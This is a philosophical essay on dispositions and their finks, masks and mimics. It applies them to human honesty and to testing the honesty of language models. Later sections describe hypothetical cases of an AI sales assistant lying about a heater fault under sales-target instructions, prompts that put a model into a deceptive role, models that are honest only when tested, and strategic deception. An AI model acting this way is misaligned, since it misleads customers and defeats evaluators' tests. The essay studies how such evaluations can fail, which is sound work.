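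Suppose that, by coincidence, anyone who struck the block with a sledgehammer in the next two seconds would hit that spot with that force. Nobody is around to do it. For those two seconds it is true that the block would shatter if struck, but it is as sturdy as ever.

Choi and Gundersen cannot exclude this as a case of interference, because nothing would change the block and nothing would step in to shatter it, as the Hater would. The reformed analysis fails too, because the block already has its weak spot and would keep it, and the weak spot and the blow would together cause the shattering. Lewis would have to say that for two seconds the block is disposed to shatter when struck, and then it no longer is.

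Specifying the stimulus more exactly does not help. Suppose we restate fragility as the disposition to break when hit in one exactly described way. The sturdy block might have its weak spot just where the blow lands, and a very delicate crystal glass might survive the blow because it is surprisingly strong at that point and angle. Any single exact test will misclassify some objects. It seems more promising to ask how many of the exact tests an object would fail.

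### Counting the cases

Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to give a response in certain conditions if and only if it would give that response in a suitable proportion of the cases in which those conditions hold. A case is a fully specific scenario that settles everything causally relevant. For a falling glass, it would include the height, the hardness of the floor, the density of the air and the laws of nature. What proportion is suitable depends on the disposition and on the context in which someone ascribes it.

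The proposal does not need to exclude finks and masks. A packed cup still breaks in many of the cases in which something strikes it, because most of those cases involve no packing. The block survives in nearly all of its cases, whatever is true for the next two seconds. The proposal also explains comparisons, which the other analyses do not. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a greater proportion of cases, and one model could be more honest than another in the same way.

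There are infinitely many cases, and nobody has a neutral way to measure proportions of them. Counting doesn't help, because each height below one metre pairs off with exactly one height below two metres, its double, so in the simplest sense there are as many drops from below one metre as from below two. Suppose instead that we measure the range of heights, and that a glass breaks whenever it falls more than half a metre. For drops of up to two metres, three quarters of the range is above half a metre, so the glass breaks in 75% of cases. But we could equally well measure the range of landing speeds. Ignoring air resistance, speed increases with the square root of height, so a half-metre drop lands at half the speed of a two-metre drop, and the same glass breaks in 50% of cases.

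For a language model, the choice of measure could easily determine whether we call it honest. If every possible string of text counts equally, almost all the "questions" are gibberish. If we weight questions by how often users ask them, rare questions hardly matter, even though some of them may give the model the most reason to lie. We therefore learn very little from the claim that a model answers honestly in 99% of cases unless we know how the cases were chosen.

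*Teleological Dispositions* gives a more direct objection. A computer's central processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding processes at once, which is why the machine has a heatsink and fans. Anyone able to build such a processor would also know that it needed cooling, so in most cases, actual or possible, in which it runs many processes, something keeps it cool. The processor is disposed to overheat even though it would do so in only a small proportion of these cases.

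Manley and Wasserman could give more weight to cases without cooling. But then they need to justify the weights without already knowing what the processor is disposed to do, which is much the same problem that defeated "normal conditions". The example itself is open to doubt because it depends on a contestable claim about how engineers behave across merely possible situations, but I find the weighting problem harder to dismiss.

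This account requires evidence from a large and varied sample of cases, along with a defence of how the tester weighted them.

### Habits and possibilities

Fara and Barbara Vetter both abandon the idea that each disposition corresponds to a conditional. In his dissertation, *Dispositions and Their Ascriptions*, Fara appeals to habitual sentences, such as "The kettle switches itself off when the water boils". Such a sentence tolerates exceptions, and it can be true of a new kettle that nobody has filled. On his account, a thing is disposed to give a response in certain conditions if and only if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it gives the response in those conditions. The packed cup has such a property, because "The cup breaks when struck" is still true as a habitual sentence even if the cup survives one blow inside its packing.

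The habitual account is close to how people talk, and it explains why exceptions don't worry them. It is less clear whether it explains what a disposition is. Somebody who doubts whether a cup is fragile will also doubt whether it "breaks when struck". If the habitual means only that the cup breaks when struck, other things being equal, Martin can ask his question again. Still, the account gives a tester two things to look for: a pattern in how the thing behaves, and some reason to think the pattern comes from the thing itself. If a model gave a long series of honest answers only because someone was filtering out its lies, the answers would be evidence of a pattern, but not that the pattern came from the model.

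Some dispositions don't seem to have a stimulus. Talkative people will talk in all sorts of situations, and Hájek mentions that light rays are disposed to follow the shortest available paths whatever happens to them. Others, such as fragility, have many stimuli, and none seems to matter more than the rest. Vetter therefore defines a disposition by its manifestation alone, and compares it to what a thing *can* do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, a thing is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough proportion of the relevant cases, and what counts as large enough depends partly on context. Schlosser replies that a disposition may have a stimulus that is too complicated to put into a short phrase.

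Vetter's account also has the problem of measuring proportions, and applying it to honesty raises another. If every question is a relevant case, the habitual liar who tells the truth about capital cities may count as disposed to answer honestly. To avoid this, the context would have to restrict the cases to those in which the speaker has a reason to answer falsely, which reintroduces the stimulus. A tester who follows Vetter doesn't need to find one exact stimulus, but she still has to decide which situations count.

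### Glasses that might not break

Hájek thinks philosophers have spent too much effort on sorcerers. Ordinary glasses are also counterexamples to the simple analysis. Suppose a glass has a 90% chance of breaking when struck. It is surely fragile, but it is not true that it *would* break if struck, because it might not. Hájek calls a disposition minkish when a thing has it but might not show it when the stimulus occurs. The "mi" stands for "might".

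Some philosophers, following Stalnaker, hold that there is a fact about what would have happened even when the outcome depends on chance. Hájek answers by supposing that somebody actually hits the fragile glass and it survives by luck, which leaves no room for dispute about whether it broke.

The problem can arise without chance. A fragile glass may have a small strong spot that would survive a blow. Since a blow might land there, it is again false that the glass would break if struck. The same example defeats the obvious repair, that a fragile thing would *probably* break if struck. If the blow landed on the strong spot, the chance of breaking would be close to zero, so it is not true that the chance would be high if the glass were struck. The repair may also be circular, because on one leading view, objective chances are themselves dispositions that come in degrees.

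The reformed analysis does no better, because it requires that B and the blow would cause the glass to break. When the glass survives by luck, nothing caused it to break, so Lewis has to deny that it was disposed to. Choi has the same problem with the simple analysis, which implies that anything disposed to break when struck must break if something strikes it. He counts this as an advantage. Hájek replies that hardly anything would then be fragile, if only because quantum mechanics leaves almost every object some tiny chance of surviving.

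How likely a response has to be depends on the disposition. Hájek suggests that rattlesnakes may be disposed to attack when provoked even if they attack less than half the time, at least by comparison with gentler snakes. Honesty requires more consistency. Someone who lies on a third of the occasions when lying would benefit him isn't honest, and calling his disposition minkish doesn't change that.

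### A model that samples its answers

Language models usually have minkish dispositions by design. Given a question, a model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The same model can therefore answer the same question honestly one time and dishonestly the next without having changed.

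Suppose a model has a 99% chance of answering honestly each time someone asks it a question it has reason to answer falsely. Hájek's argument implies that the conditional "if asked, the model would answer honestly" is false, because the model might lie. Whether the model is honest is a separate question, which depends on how high a standard the word sets. A single lie would show that the conditional was false on that occasion, but not that the model lacked a strong disposition to be honest. A perfect test score wouldn't show that the model never lies, because if its answers are independent, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 such questions without a lie and about a 5% chance of getting through 300.

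Both of Hájek's problems can arise here, and they can produce the same score. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering each question honestly, while another always answers honestly on nine tenths of the questions and always lies on the rest. If a tester asks each model 1,000 different questions once, she should expect about 900 honest answers from both. To tell them apart, she has to ask the same questions repeatedly. The first model will lie occasionally on almost any question, while the second will lie every time on the same hundred or so, which correspond to the strong spot on a glass.

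Engineers can remove most of the randomness from a model's answers by making it always choose the most probable next token, but a small change in a question's wording might still turn an honest answer into a lie. Testing the model this way can also hide a risk, because a lie that would appear 40% of the time under random sampling might never appear.

Manley and Wasserman's account needs an adjustment to cover random answers. If the outcome is chancy in every fully specified case, there may be no case in which the model *would* answer honestly, and the proportion would be zero. A natural remedy is to average the chances over the cases:

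H = Σ w(c) × P(honest answer in c)

Here c runs over the cases, assumed for simplicity to be finite in number, w(c) is the weight given to case c, and the weights add up to one. The two models in the example both score 0.9 if all questions have equal weight. Repeated sampling gives good estimates of the probabilities but cannot determine the weights, and a tester who never puts the model in certain kinds of case has no estimate of the probabilities for those cases.

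Randomness also makes masks harder to recognise. A coin can land heads without its disposition to land tails being masked, and a model that usually answers honestly can lie without anything having interfered. *On Dispositional Masks* proposes that a mask makes a disposition less likely to manifest, or makes it manifest to a lower degree. On this account, bubble wrap that cuts a glass's chance of breaking from 10% to 1% is a mask even if the glass breaks. To detect a mask, a tester has to compare how often the response occurs with and without the suspected interference, over many trials. A lower rate with the interference would show that it made a difference, but not whether it was a mask or a fink.

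## Do finks and masks trouble the judgment that a person is honest?

We usually judge that someone is honest from a few occasions that we did not arrange, and on most of them the person had little reason to lie. We can't test a neighbour the way a manufacturer can test glasses, by comparing how often they break with and without their packing. If human honesty can have masks and mimics, some of our judgments are wrong, and seeing more of the person might not correct them.

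### Not distorting the facts

Philosophers wrote almost nothing about the virtue of honesty for about fifty years before Christian Miller published a book on it in 2021. According to the Honesty Project, based at Wake Forest University and Carnegie Mellon University, his central idea is that an honest person reliably does not intentionally distort the facts as she sees them. Miller wants this to cover cheating, promise-breaking and misleading people as well as lying. An essay for the John Templeton Foundation gives the example of a student who intentionally misrepresents how he is doing by lying to his parents about his grades. In *Can We Be Honest?*, an interview with Miller's Book Review, Miller says he also includes stealing, which fits less obviously, because most people would not call someone honest who took a toy from a child.

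The definition concerns the facts as the speaker sees them, so the station clerk with the out-of-date timetable counts as honest and the clerk who told the truth by accident does not. In *Honesty and the Truth*, Dougherty (2024) argues against making honesty subjective in this way.

Miller's full definition also includes motives. An honest person avoids distorting the facts mainly for good reasons, such as duty or concern for others, rather than self-interest. These reasons must be strong enough to move her, must cover everyone and not only her friends, and must hold in situations that have never come up. She must also have no significant bad motive for distorting the facts. The clerk who behaves only while his manager is there fails nearly all of these conditions.

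Orbiter's *The Neglected Virtue* holds that virtue requires both good psychology and good behaviour. The psychology includes feelings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a courageous person as disposed to feel exactly as much fear as the situation calls for. The honest person's dislike of successful deception is also part of the psychology. According to the encyclopedia, a single dishonest act need not show that someone lacks a generally honest character.

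These requirements make mimics of honesty very common. Ordinary self-interest can mimic honesty, whereas it takes an angel or a man with an unusual hatred of styrofoam to mimic fragility. A waiter who reports his tips accurately because his employer counts them behaves as an honest waiter would. Fear can also mask a bad disposition. The encyclopedia describes a man who would abuse children if he thought he could get away with it, but is too afraid of the police station across the street from the playground. There is something morally wrong with him even though he never harms anyone.

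For most everyday judgments of character, finks are less of a problem than masks and mimics. A treasurer might be incorruptible until the offer of a bribe changed what she valued. She would resemble Martin's live wire on the reverse cycle, but hardly anyone would say that she had been honest until the offer came. According to Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Aristotle held that a virtue is "permanent and hard to change" and typically shows itself in the most demanding circumstances. A glass can be fragile even if its fragility would vanish at a touch, because nobody expects fragility to last. But we expect honesty to last, so a person whose honesty would vanish under temptation was probably never honest. An outside agent could still act as a fink, for example by drugging a truthful witness whenever a lawyer stood up to question her.

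### Inconsistent schoolchildren

Whether people have a disposition as broad as honesty is partly an empirical question. In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published *Studies in Deceit*, part of a large inquiry into honesty and deception in schoolchildren. Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, reports that they found the children inconsistent even across quite similar situations. They concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation". A year later Theodore Newcomb found much the same for introversion and extraversion in 51 "problem boys". In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that broad personality traits require very consistent behaviour, and that nobody had demonstrated it.

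Inconsistency from one test to the next is compatible with lasting differences between children. Psychologists measure consistency with a correlation, which is 1 when scores on one test predict scores on another perfectly and 0 when they are no help. Suppose, purely for illustration, that any two tests of honesty have a correlation of 0.2. Knowing how a child behaved on one test would then tell us very little about how she will behave on the next. But the peculiarities of particular tests partly cancel out when we average many of them. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the correlation between the average of k tests and the average of another k is:

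R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and k = 20, R is about 0.83. So a psychologist who could hardly predict any of a child's individual acts could still predict the child's long-run average quite well.

William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme build a theory of traits on this kind of pattern. As *Against Reductivist Character Realism* explains, they describe a trait by how a person's states are distributed over time. Over two weeks, Emma might swing between moderate and very high generosity, while Ingrid's usual level is between low and moderate. Emma is more generous, even though she is unpredictable from day to day.

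This seems about right for generosity, but a child who cheats on four tests out of twenty may be more honest than most of her class and still not be honest. We also can't tell from her average why she cheated on those four.

Hartshorne and May's conclusion is too strong if we take it literally. If honesty depended only on the situation, all children in the same situation would behave alike. Doris doesn't believe that, and complains that critics have attributed similar exaggerations to his side. He accepts that people differ in their dispositions, but thinks these are much narrower than words like "honest" suggest.

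### From inconsistent behaviour to narrow traits

Doris starts from the conditional that if a person has a trait, she will show the relevant behaviour in situations that call for it, with a probability markedly above chance. He adds that only some situations are good tests. If nearly everyone returns a dropped wallet when the owner is watching, returning it is poor evidence of honesty. He calls a situation diagnostic when it is unfavourable enough to a kind of behaviour that, if the behaviour occurs, the person's disposition explains it better than the situation does.

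Doris then distinguishes consistent traits, which show across very different situations, from stable traits, which show over repeated trials of similar ones. People usually expect a virtue to be both, but he argues that systematic observation supports only stability. He infers that people have collections of "local" traits, each tied to a particular kind of situation. Someone might be reliably honest when playing cards with friends but reliably dishonest on her tax return. "Honest when tested" would also be a local trait, whether in a person or a language model.

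One of his examples is an experiment that Alice Isen and Paula Levin published in 1972. The experimenters left a dime in the coin return of a phone booth in a shopping plaza for some callers but not others. As each caller left the booth, an assistant dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who didn't find one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, most of the people who helped would not have done so without the dime.

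This is good evidence that a trivial feature of a situation can matter more than character, at least for small favours and in a sample of 41. It is weaker evidence for local traits, because each caller had only one chance to help, so the experiment could not show that anyone reliably helps after finding a dime. Doris relies on other research for the claim that people behave stably when similar situations recur.

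Inferring local traits from inconsistent behaviour also assumes that masks did not cause the inconsistency. The woman who cheats on her tax return might have a general disposition to be honest, and something about tax returns might mask it. Two people could agree about everything she has ever done and still disagree about whether she has this general disposition or only local traits.

### The friendly person who never shows it

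Doris discusses a case of this kind in *Character and Consistency*. Suppose a man is friendly but so shy that his friendliness never shows, because every situation that triggers one trait also triggers the other. He has the disposition to be friendly, but he would not act in a friendly way in those situations. People do say that someone is really very nice, just a little shy. The mask here is another disposition of the same person, whereas the packing that masks a cup's fragility is separate from the cup.

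He concedes that such examples seem to refute the conditional analysis of traits, but says this does not matter for his purposes, because he is interested in evidence for traits and not in what the word "trait" means. When someone's behaviour fits the conditional, we have reason to attribute the trait, and when it doesn't, we have reason to withhold it. If a man repeatedly fails to act in a friendly way, the burden of proof is on whoever insists that he is friendly.

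This is a sensible rule, but the weight repeated failures deserve depends on the kind of mask. Suppose half of all friendly people are too shy ever to speak to strangers at parties, the other half always do, and unfriendly people never do. An unfriendly guest is then twice as likely as a friendly one to be silent at a given party. The ratio is the same for silence at fifty parties, because a shy friendly guest would be silent at all fifty. We would learn more by seeing the guest once among old friends.

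A mask that comes and goes is unlikely to explain several failures in a row. If tiredness kept friendly people quiet at one party in ten, independently each time, three silent parties in a row would be a thousand times as likely from an unfriendly guest as from a friendly one. Doris's rule therefore works well against somebody who blames repeated failures on a run of bad days. It works less well against somebody who blames them all on one lasting mask, since more observations of the same kind do not bear on that claim.

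What counts as evidence that a person is honest therefore depends partly on how honesty is defined. On the simple conditional analysis, anyone who fails to act honestly in the right situation lacks the trait at that moment. Someone who accepts masks will first ask whether something else stopped the person from showing it.

### Pleading a mask

If we accept masks, a defender of character can always explain away contrary behaviour by saying that something masked the trait. Gordon Allport, one of the founders of personality psychology, wrote that even habits inconsistent with a trait do not prove that the trait is absent. Doris replies that if a contrary habit does not count against a trait, it is hard to see what could, and he warns that a theory that allows so much contrary behaviour is unfalsifiable.

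He is right about the bare plea that something must have masked a person's honesty. If a man's sister explains each of his lies this way, no lie could ever count against her claim that he is honest, and she could defend any swindler in the same way. But if she says that he lied because he was feverish, she implies that he had a fever when he lied, that fever can confuse people, and that he should stop lying when he recovers. We can check each of these claims. If he lies just as much in good health, she was wrong about the fever. She can then name another mask, but each replacement makes it less plausible that he was ever honest.

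The sister cannot cite temptation as a mask, because a reason to answer falsely is part of the stimulus for honesty. Saying that a large bribe masked a man's honesty is like saying that a hammer masked a glass's toughness. Shyness can much more plausibly mask friendliness, because it is not a reason to be unfriendly. Miller's definition leads to a similar result, since someone with a strong selfish motive for distorting the facts lacks part of what honesty requires. This leaves very few internal masks for honesty. Confusion and exhaustion may qualify, and perhaps terror, although Aristotle's standard would make even terror part of the test.

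*Against Reductivist Character Realism* describes a theory that would give the sister something definite to look for. Miller thinks a trait is just a cluster of dispositions to form certain beliefs and desires. In his account of helping, moods and feelings such as embarrassment are outside the trait but can encourage or inhibit helpful behaviour. If we apply this to honesty, a masked honest person would still have the relevant beliefs and desires when she lied, but something outside the cluster would have stopped them from having their usual effect. The paper rejects Miller's reduction and argues that the trait explains the beliefs and desires, not the reverse. On either view, an investigator would need some access to what the person believed and wanted.

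Asking a person to explain herself is an obvious way to judge whether she is honest, but not a very good one. Doris expects a person with a virtue to mention the right sort of considerations when asked, but he also quotes a review that found little or no correlation between what people report about their traits and how they behave. Self-reports of honesty are especially hard to trust, because a dishonest person has good reason to claim honest motives.

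### Virtue as more than behaviour

Some philosophers think the situationists were testing the wrong thing. Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, says that their experiments look for dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, isolated from how people reason. In the older tradition, character is a person's whole set of motivations, including her beliefs about the world and her ultimate goals. A schoolboy might copy answers in a test he thinks is pointless and refuse to copy in one he respects. An observer who records only whether he copies will call him inconsistent, although both actions follow from what he values.

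This doesn't make the boy honest, but it does mean that he can behave inconsistently and still have a settled character, which Hartshorne and May's conclusion seemed to rule out. According to Kamtekar, people behave inconsistently because obstacles keep them from organising their motivations to support one another. She thinks few people fully achieve this, but that those who don't still have character traits.

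Alzola (2012), in *The Possibility of Virtue*, goes further and argues that psychologists cannot infer virtues from overt behaviour at all, because different traits can produce the same behaviour. The waiter who fears his employer, for example, acts the same way as a waiter who is honest. This is a good objection to measuring honesty by counting honest acts, but it applies equally to inferences from good behaviour. If a child's cheating does not show that she lacks the virtue, her not cheating does not show that she has it. A defender of character who relies on this reply therefore gives up most of the evidence people ordinarily use to judge each other honest.

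Doris replies to philosophers who locate virtue mainly in how a person sees the world by imagining an epitaph nobody would want: "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely". A virtue may involve more than behaviour, but it has to make some difference to behaviour, and a defender who says it made none on a particular occasion has to explain why. Kamtekar and Alzola seem best read as adding to the evidence a judge of character needs, since she has to know why people act as well as what they do.

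### Delusions as masked capacities

Psychology offers an example of how someone might supply that further evidence. People with delusions seem not to respond to evidence. A patient may insist that she is dead while agreeing that her heart is beating. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, argues that such patients can respond rationally to evidence about their delusions, but that other factors mask this capacity. At first, this looks like the sister's plea, since the patients behave just as we would expect if they lacked the capacity.

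Flores supports the claim with signs that do not depend on the patient giving up the delusion. Patients try to fit awkward evidence into their story when they could ignore it. Some agree that a stranger would find the story hard to believe. Patients also avoid evidence, which would be puzzling if evidence could not affect them. One patient wrote that he was afraid to check his ideas against reality in case they collapsed.

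Flores also names the masks, so others can look for them. In the Capgras delusion, a patient believes an impostor has replaced someone close to him. He recognises the face but lacks the usual emotional reaction to it, so every meeting renews his sense that something is wrong. Other masks are the wish to keep a comforting belief and certain biases in reasoning. Training patients to notice these biases helps treat delusions, as we would expect if the biases were masks.

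Some patients do change their minds. One woman who believed she was dead said she had known her grandmother was dead because her grandmother lay still with her eyes closed. She admitted that she herself was moving and talking, and became less certain. Within a week her delusion seemed to have gone. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps a patient test beliefs against evidence, also works for some delusions, though Flores notes that its effects are mostly small to medium and that many patients don't respond.

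A sceptic could say that therapy *gives* patients the capacity, just as the electro-fink makes a dead wire able to conduct. Flores answers that a few sessions are unlikely to change the structure of a mind so deeply. This is a judgment about what is plausible, but it is reasonable, especially for the woman who recovered within a week.

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, proposes that an attitude is not a belief if a person receives evidence in suitable conditions, with no masks at work, and still does not revise it rationally. This test, too, requires investigators to decide in advance what counts as a mask. Flores admits that masks make it hard to tell by casual observation which attitudes would pass.

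A defender of somebody's honesty could look for similar signs. A man who goes out of his way to avoid a question when lying would be easier shows some resistance to lying. So does a witness who lied while dazed after an accident and later corrected the lie to her own disadvantage. Neither sign is conclusive, since the man might be a poor liar and the witness might fear prosecution. But either sign could have been absent, and the sister's plea about her brother didn't depend on any such sign.

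The comparison has a limit, because Flores argues only for a capacity. A runner can have the capacity to finish ten kilometres in under forty minutes even if she usually fails, as long as she would succeed when rested, uninjured and trying hard. A liar can have the capacity to tell the truth, but to be honest he would have to tell it reliably, even when it is inconvenient. If a prison censor rewrote every letter a woman sent, she could be perfectly honest even though none of her letters were, because the mask would be external to her. If the mask were instead her own vanity, which led her to write false letters, she would still have the capacity for honesty, but few people would call her honest.

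## What in an AI system could be honest, and what would count as a fink, a mask or a mimic of its honesty?

It is less clear what we are calling honest when we talk about an AI product than when we talk about a neighbour. Suppose a shop sells heaters through a chat assistant, and one heater has a switch that can overheat. A developer trained the assistant's language model and licensed it to the shop. The shop wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a customer's first message, and added a filter that checks each reply before the customer sees it. A customer asks whether that heater is safe and reads that it is. The model may have lied, or the filter may have replaced an honest warning with a more cheerful reply. Anyone who calls the assistant dishonest has to say which of these they mean.

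Her choice also affects what counts as interference. The same event can be a fink for one bearer and a mask for another, as with the reactor and its boron rods. The filter is part of the shop's product but outside the model.

### Where the model stops

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin treat the mathematical function at the core of a language model as the model itself. This function scores each possible next token, a word or word fragment. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Harding and Sharadin treat everything developers put around the function as background conditions, including the program that divides text into tokens, the procedure for sampling a token from the scores, the system prompt and any filters.

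They compare this with testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The lighting in the room affects how well he does, but it isn't part of Kevin. They likewise treat prompts and sampling methods as separate from the model, because researchers routinely vary both between tests and still consider themselves to be testing the same model.

Harding and Sharadin regard the choice as largely a matter of convention, and offer a rule for making it. If testers hold a feature fixed in every test, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. A shop that always runs its assistant with the same system prompt can therefore count the prompt as part of what it is testing, but the model's developer cannot, because other customers will write other prompts.

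### Would an honest model be one that is honest when it tries?

Harding and Sharadin draw this boundary to explain what it is for a model to have a capability. On their account, a model has a capability if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across a range of suitable questions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. Without assuming that models have wills, they say a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at that task.

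Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. This would be no evidence of addition if the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever he asked. A tester can change the question in two ways to check whether the model is adding. If she replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding should change its answer, but one that is repeating a number will say 57 again. If she replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", a model that is adding should keep its answer, but one that is picking random numbers between 50 and 60 probably won't.

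This is a good way to distinguish the ability to add from a lucky correct answer. It doesn't work as an analysis of honesty, because it would count a model as honest if it reliably answered honestly whenever it tried to, and almost every competent liar meets that condition.

Harding and Sharadin recommend a testing procedure in which the tester discards every output that was not directed at the task and scores the rest. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions honestly and lies on the other 40, and the tester can tell that the lies were meant to mislead her. She would discard all 40, and the model would score 60 out of 60. The procedure has the tester decide what the model is trying to do before she scores it, but that is what a test of honesty needs to measure.

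The phrase "some background conditions" causes a second problem. It suits capabilities, since someone who can swim only in calm water can still swim. But if we apply it to honesty, a model that told the truth under one carefully worded prompt and lied under all the others would count as honest.

None of this counts against the analysis as an account of capabilities. Harding and Sharadin say in a note that people often want to know how often a model will do something, and that it then makes sense to measure the model's propensity to try. Honesty is almost entirely a matter of that propensity. Their account of chatbot training fits this too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this changes how often the model tries to do something, but mostly doesn't change what it would succeed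 at if it tried. A model trained not to write hate speech usually still can. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to be honest doesn't have to teach it how to say what it believes.

Their method of changing the question is still useful because it can show what an answer depends on. An honest answer should change when new evidence changes what the model believes, but not when someone increases the reward for lying. If the heater assistant reports a fault whenever the repair records show one, whatever its instructions say about sales targets, its answers seem directed at stating what it believes. Harding and Sharadin caution that no amount of behaviour settles what an output was directed at. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists several possible sources of a single compliant response, including a stable representation of the relevant value, a rule of thumb tied to signs of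 evaluation, and strategic deception.

### Weights, running models and products

The heater assistant contains at least three things that someone might call honest. The first is the fixed set of weights, which the developer can copy to any number of machines. The second is the running model, which is those weights in use in one conversation, together with what they have processed so far. The third is the product, which includes the shop's filter.

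Philosophers have recently debated a similar choice about where a mind would be, if a language model had one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. It reports that David Chalmers rejects the model, understood as an abstract function, because it need not exist anywhere in the world, does not change during a conversation and, when running, behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because a data centre in New York might process one message of a conversation and one in Texas the next, while a single processor handles several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin are therefore led to the running model, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware, which they call the virtual instance.

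They also explain how the conversation becomes part of the running model. For each token, the model's attention layers compute two lists of numbers, a key that indexes the information available and a value that carries it. The system stores both in a cache. At each later token, the model forms a query, matches it against the stored keys and draws in the values whose keys match best. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens when it processes the 101st token of a text. So the running model has an internal state that the conversation has shaped. This state helps to cause the model's next answer, so it can contain part of a causal basis for honesty.

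Honesty presupposes beliefs, and the running model is also the natural place to look for them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models, unlike early ones, behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes those beliefs. If a customer pastes in a recall notice for the heater, the running model in that conversation may come to believe that the heater is dangerous, while the same weights produce no such belief in other conversations.

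Fixed weights cannot be honest in quite the way a person is, because they have no single set of beliefs for the answers to match. But they can have a related disposition. We can call a set of weights honest if the running models it produces, over a suitable range of contexts, do not state what they believe at the time to be false. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the characters encoded in weights are only potential minds until a conversation makes them actual. Even if that is right, the weights can have this disposition before any conversation begins, just as salt is soluble before it is put in water.

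The third of Chalmers's reasons is harder to answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes much the same complaint about research on scheming AI, that models have no unique personality and will take on many roles when prompted. If a set of weights can produce an honest librarian in one conversation and a swindler in the next, it may have no disposition worth calling honesty or dishonesty. But training does change how models behave across contexts. Beckmann and Butlin discuss experiments in which further training on a narrow task, writing insecure computer code, changed models' weights so that they took on a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations too. Whether a particular set of weights is consistent enough to count as honest is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may well be no.

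Partly because of such experiments, Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the relevant individual is a persona, a character such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to play. But if honesty is a trait of the assistant persona, then whenever the model lies, a developer can say that a different character was speaking and that the assistant is as honest as ever. The sister made the same excuse when she blamed each of her brother's lies on some mask, and the developer's version is empty for the same reason unless the developer has independent evidence that the character changed.

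*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studies five conceptions of what a model's "I" refers to, including its weights, a running instance and the whole family of related models. If training can instil any of these conceptions, asking a model whether it is honest will not show whether its answer is about the weights, the instance or something else.

We may not need to choose one bearer of honesty for every purpose. A customer cares about the product because that is all she deals with. The developer has to care about the weights because other companies will use them with different prompts and filters. The running model matters most to someone who has just received an answer and wants to know whether to trust the next one.

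### What a prompt cannot do to fixed weights

What we choose as the bearer of honesty affects how we test for it. The argument below is based on the definitions and on how language models work, and no experiment has established it.

A fink has to change the causal basis of a disposition. If the bearer is a fixed set of weights, that basis must be some property of the weights. Processing a prompt does not alter the weights, so no prompt can remove or supply the basis, and a test cannot be a fink for fixed weights. If honest weights produce a lie during a test, something must have masked their honesty. If weights that lack honesty produce an honest answer, either the question provided no reason to lie or something mimicked honesty.

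Training is the exception. Suppose a developer tests a model over several weeks and uses each day's results to adjust the weights overnight. A model that was dishonest on Monday might give honest answers by Friday because the testing has changed it, much as Martin's machine makes a dead wire live. Monday's training comes too late to affect Monday's answers, so no single question is a fink, though the whole course of testing could be. Harding and Sharadin hold that further training produces a new model, so on their view Monday's model never became honest and the developer replaced it. If the bearer is instead whatever the company currently sells under a certain name, it persists through the training and gains a disposition.

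The argument helps an investigator work out why a model's answers misled her, though it may seem trivial that a test cannot change a bearer that cannot change during the test. If she cares about the weights, the cause lies in the prompt, the sampling, the filter or some other part of the surroundings, and she can run the same weights again without any of them. The owner of a single glass cannot be sure that her glass is still the same, because the sorcerer may have changed it. A developer can also make as many exact copies of the weights as she likes. By Lewis's principle that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, whatever she learns about one copy's dispositions is true of them all.

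The running model is different because each new message changes its stored state. A message can therefore act as a fink by changing the state that would have produced an honest answer. Every question changes the running model a little, but that doesn't make every question a fink, since a struck glass also bends and vibrates without losing its fragility. A message removes a running model's honesty only if the model would afterwards also lie in reply to other questions that it would previously have answered honestly. If the message spoils only one answer, it looks more like a mask.

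A system prompt that makes the heater assistant dishonest helps to produce a dishonest running model. It is not a fink, because it was in place before the test and so was not caused by the tester's question. A tester who then records a lie has made no mistake about that running model.

### One assistant, four misleading tests

Each kind of interference could affect a test of the heater assistant. In every case, the tester asks whether the heater is safe, and the model believes it is not. The model has some reason to lie because its instructions mention sales targets. The cases are invented, but their elements are common. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes, for example, that language models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

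| Kind of case | What happens | Bearer | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finkish honesty | The running model would have told the truth. The tester introduces her question with a long story about a salesman who never loses a sale. As the model processes the story it takes on the salesman's character, and it denies the fault. | Running model | False failure |
| Finkish lack of honesty | Earlier messages have already put the running model into the salesman's character, and it would lie to an ordinary customer. The tester's question cites safety law and asks for a formal statement. This turns the model into a careful adviser, and it reports the fault. | Running model | False pass |
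| Masked honesty | The model writes an honest warning. A filter that removes discouraging language replaces it with "This heater is safe." | Running model or weights | False failure |
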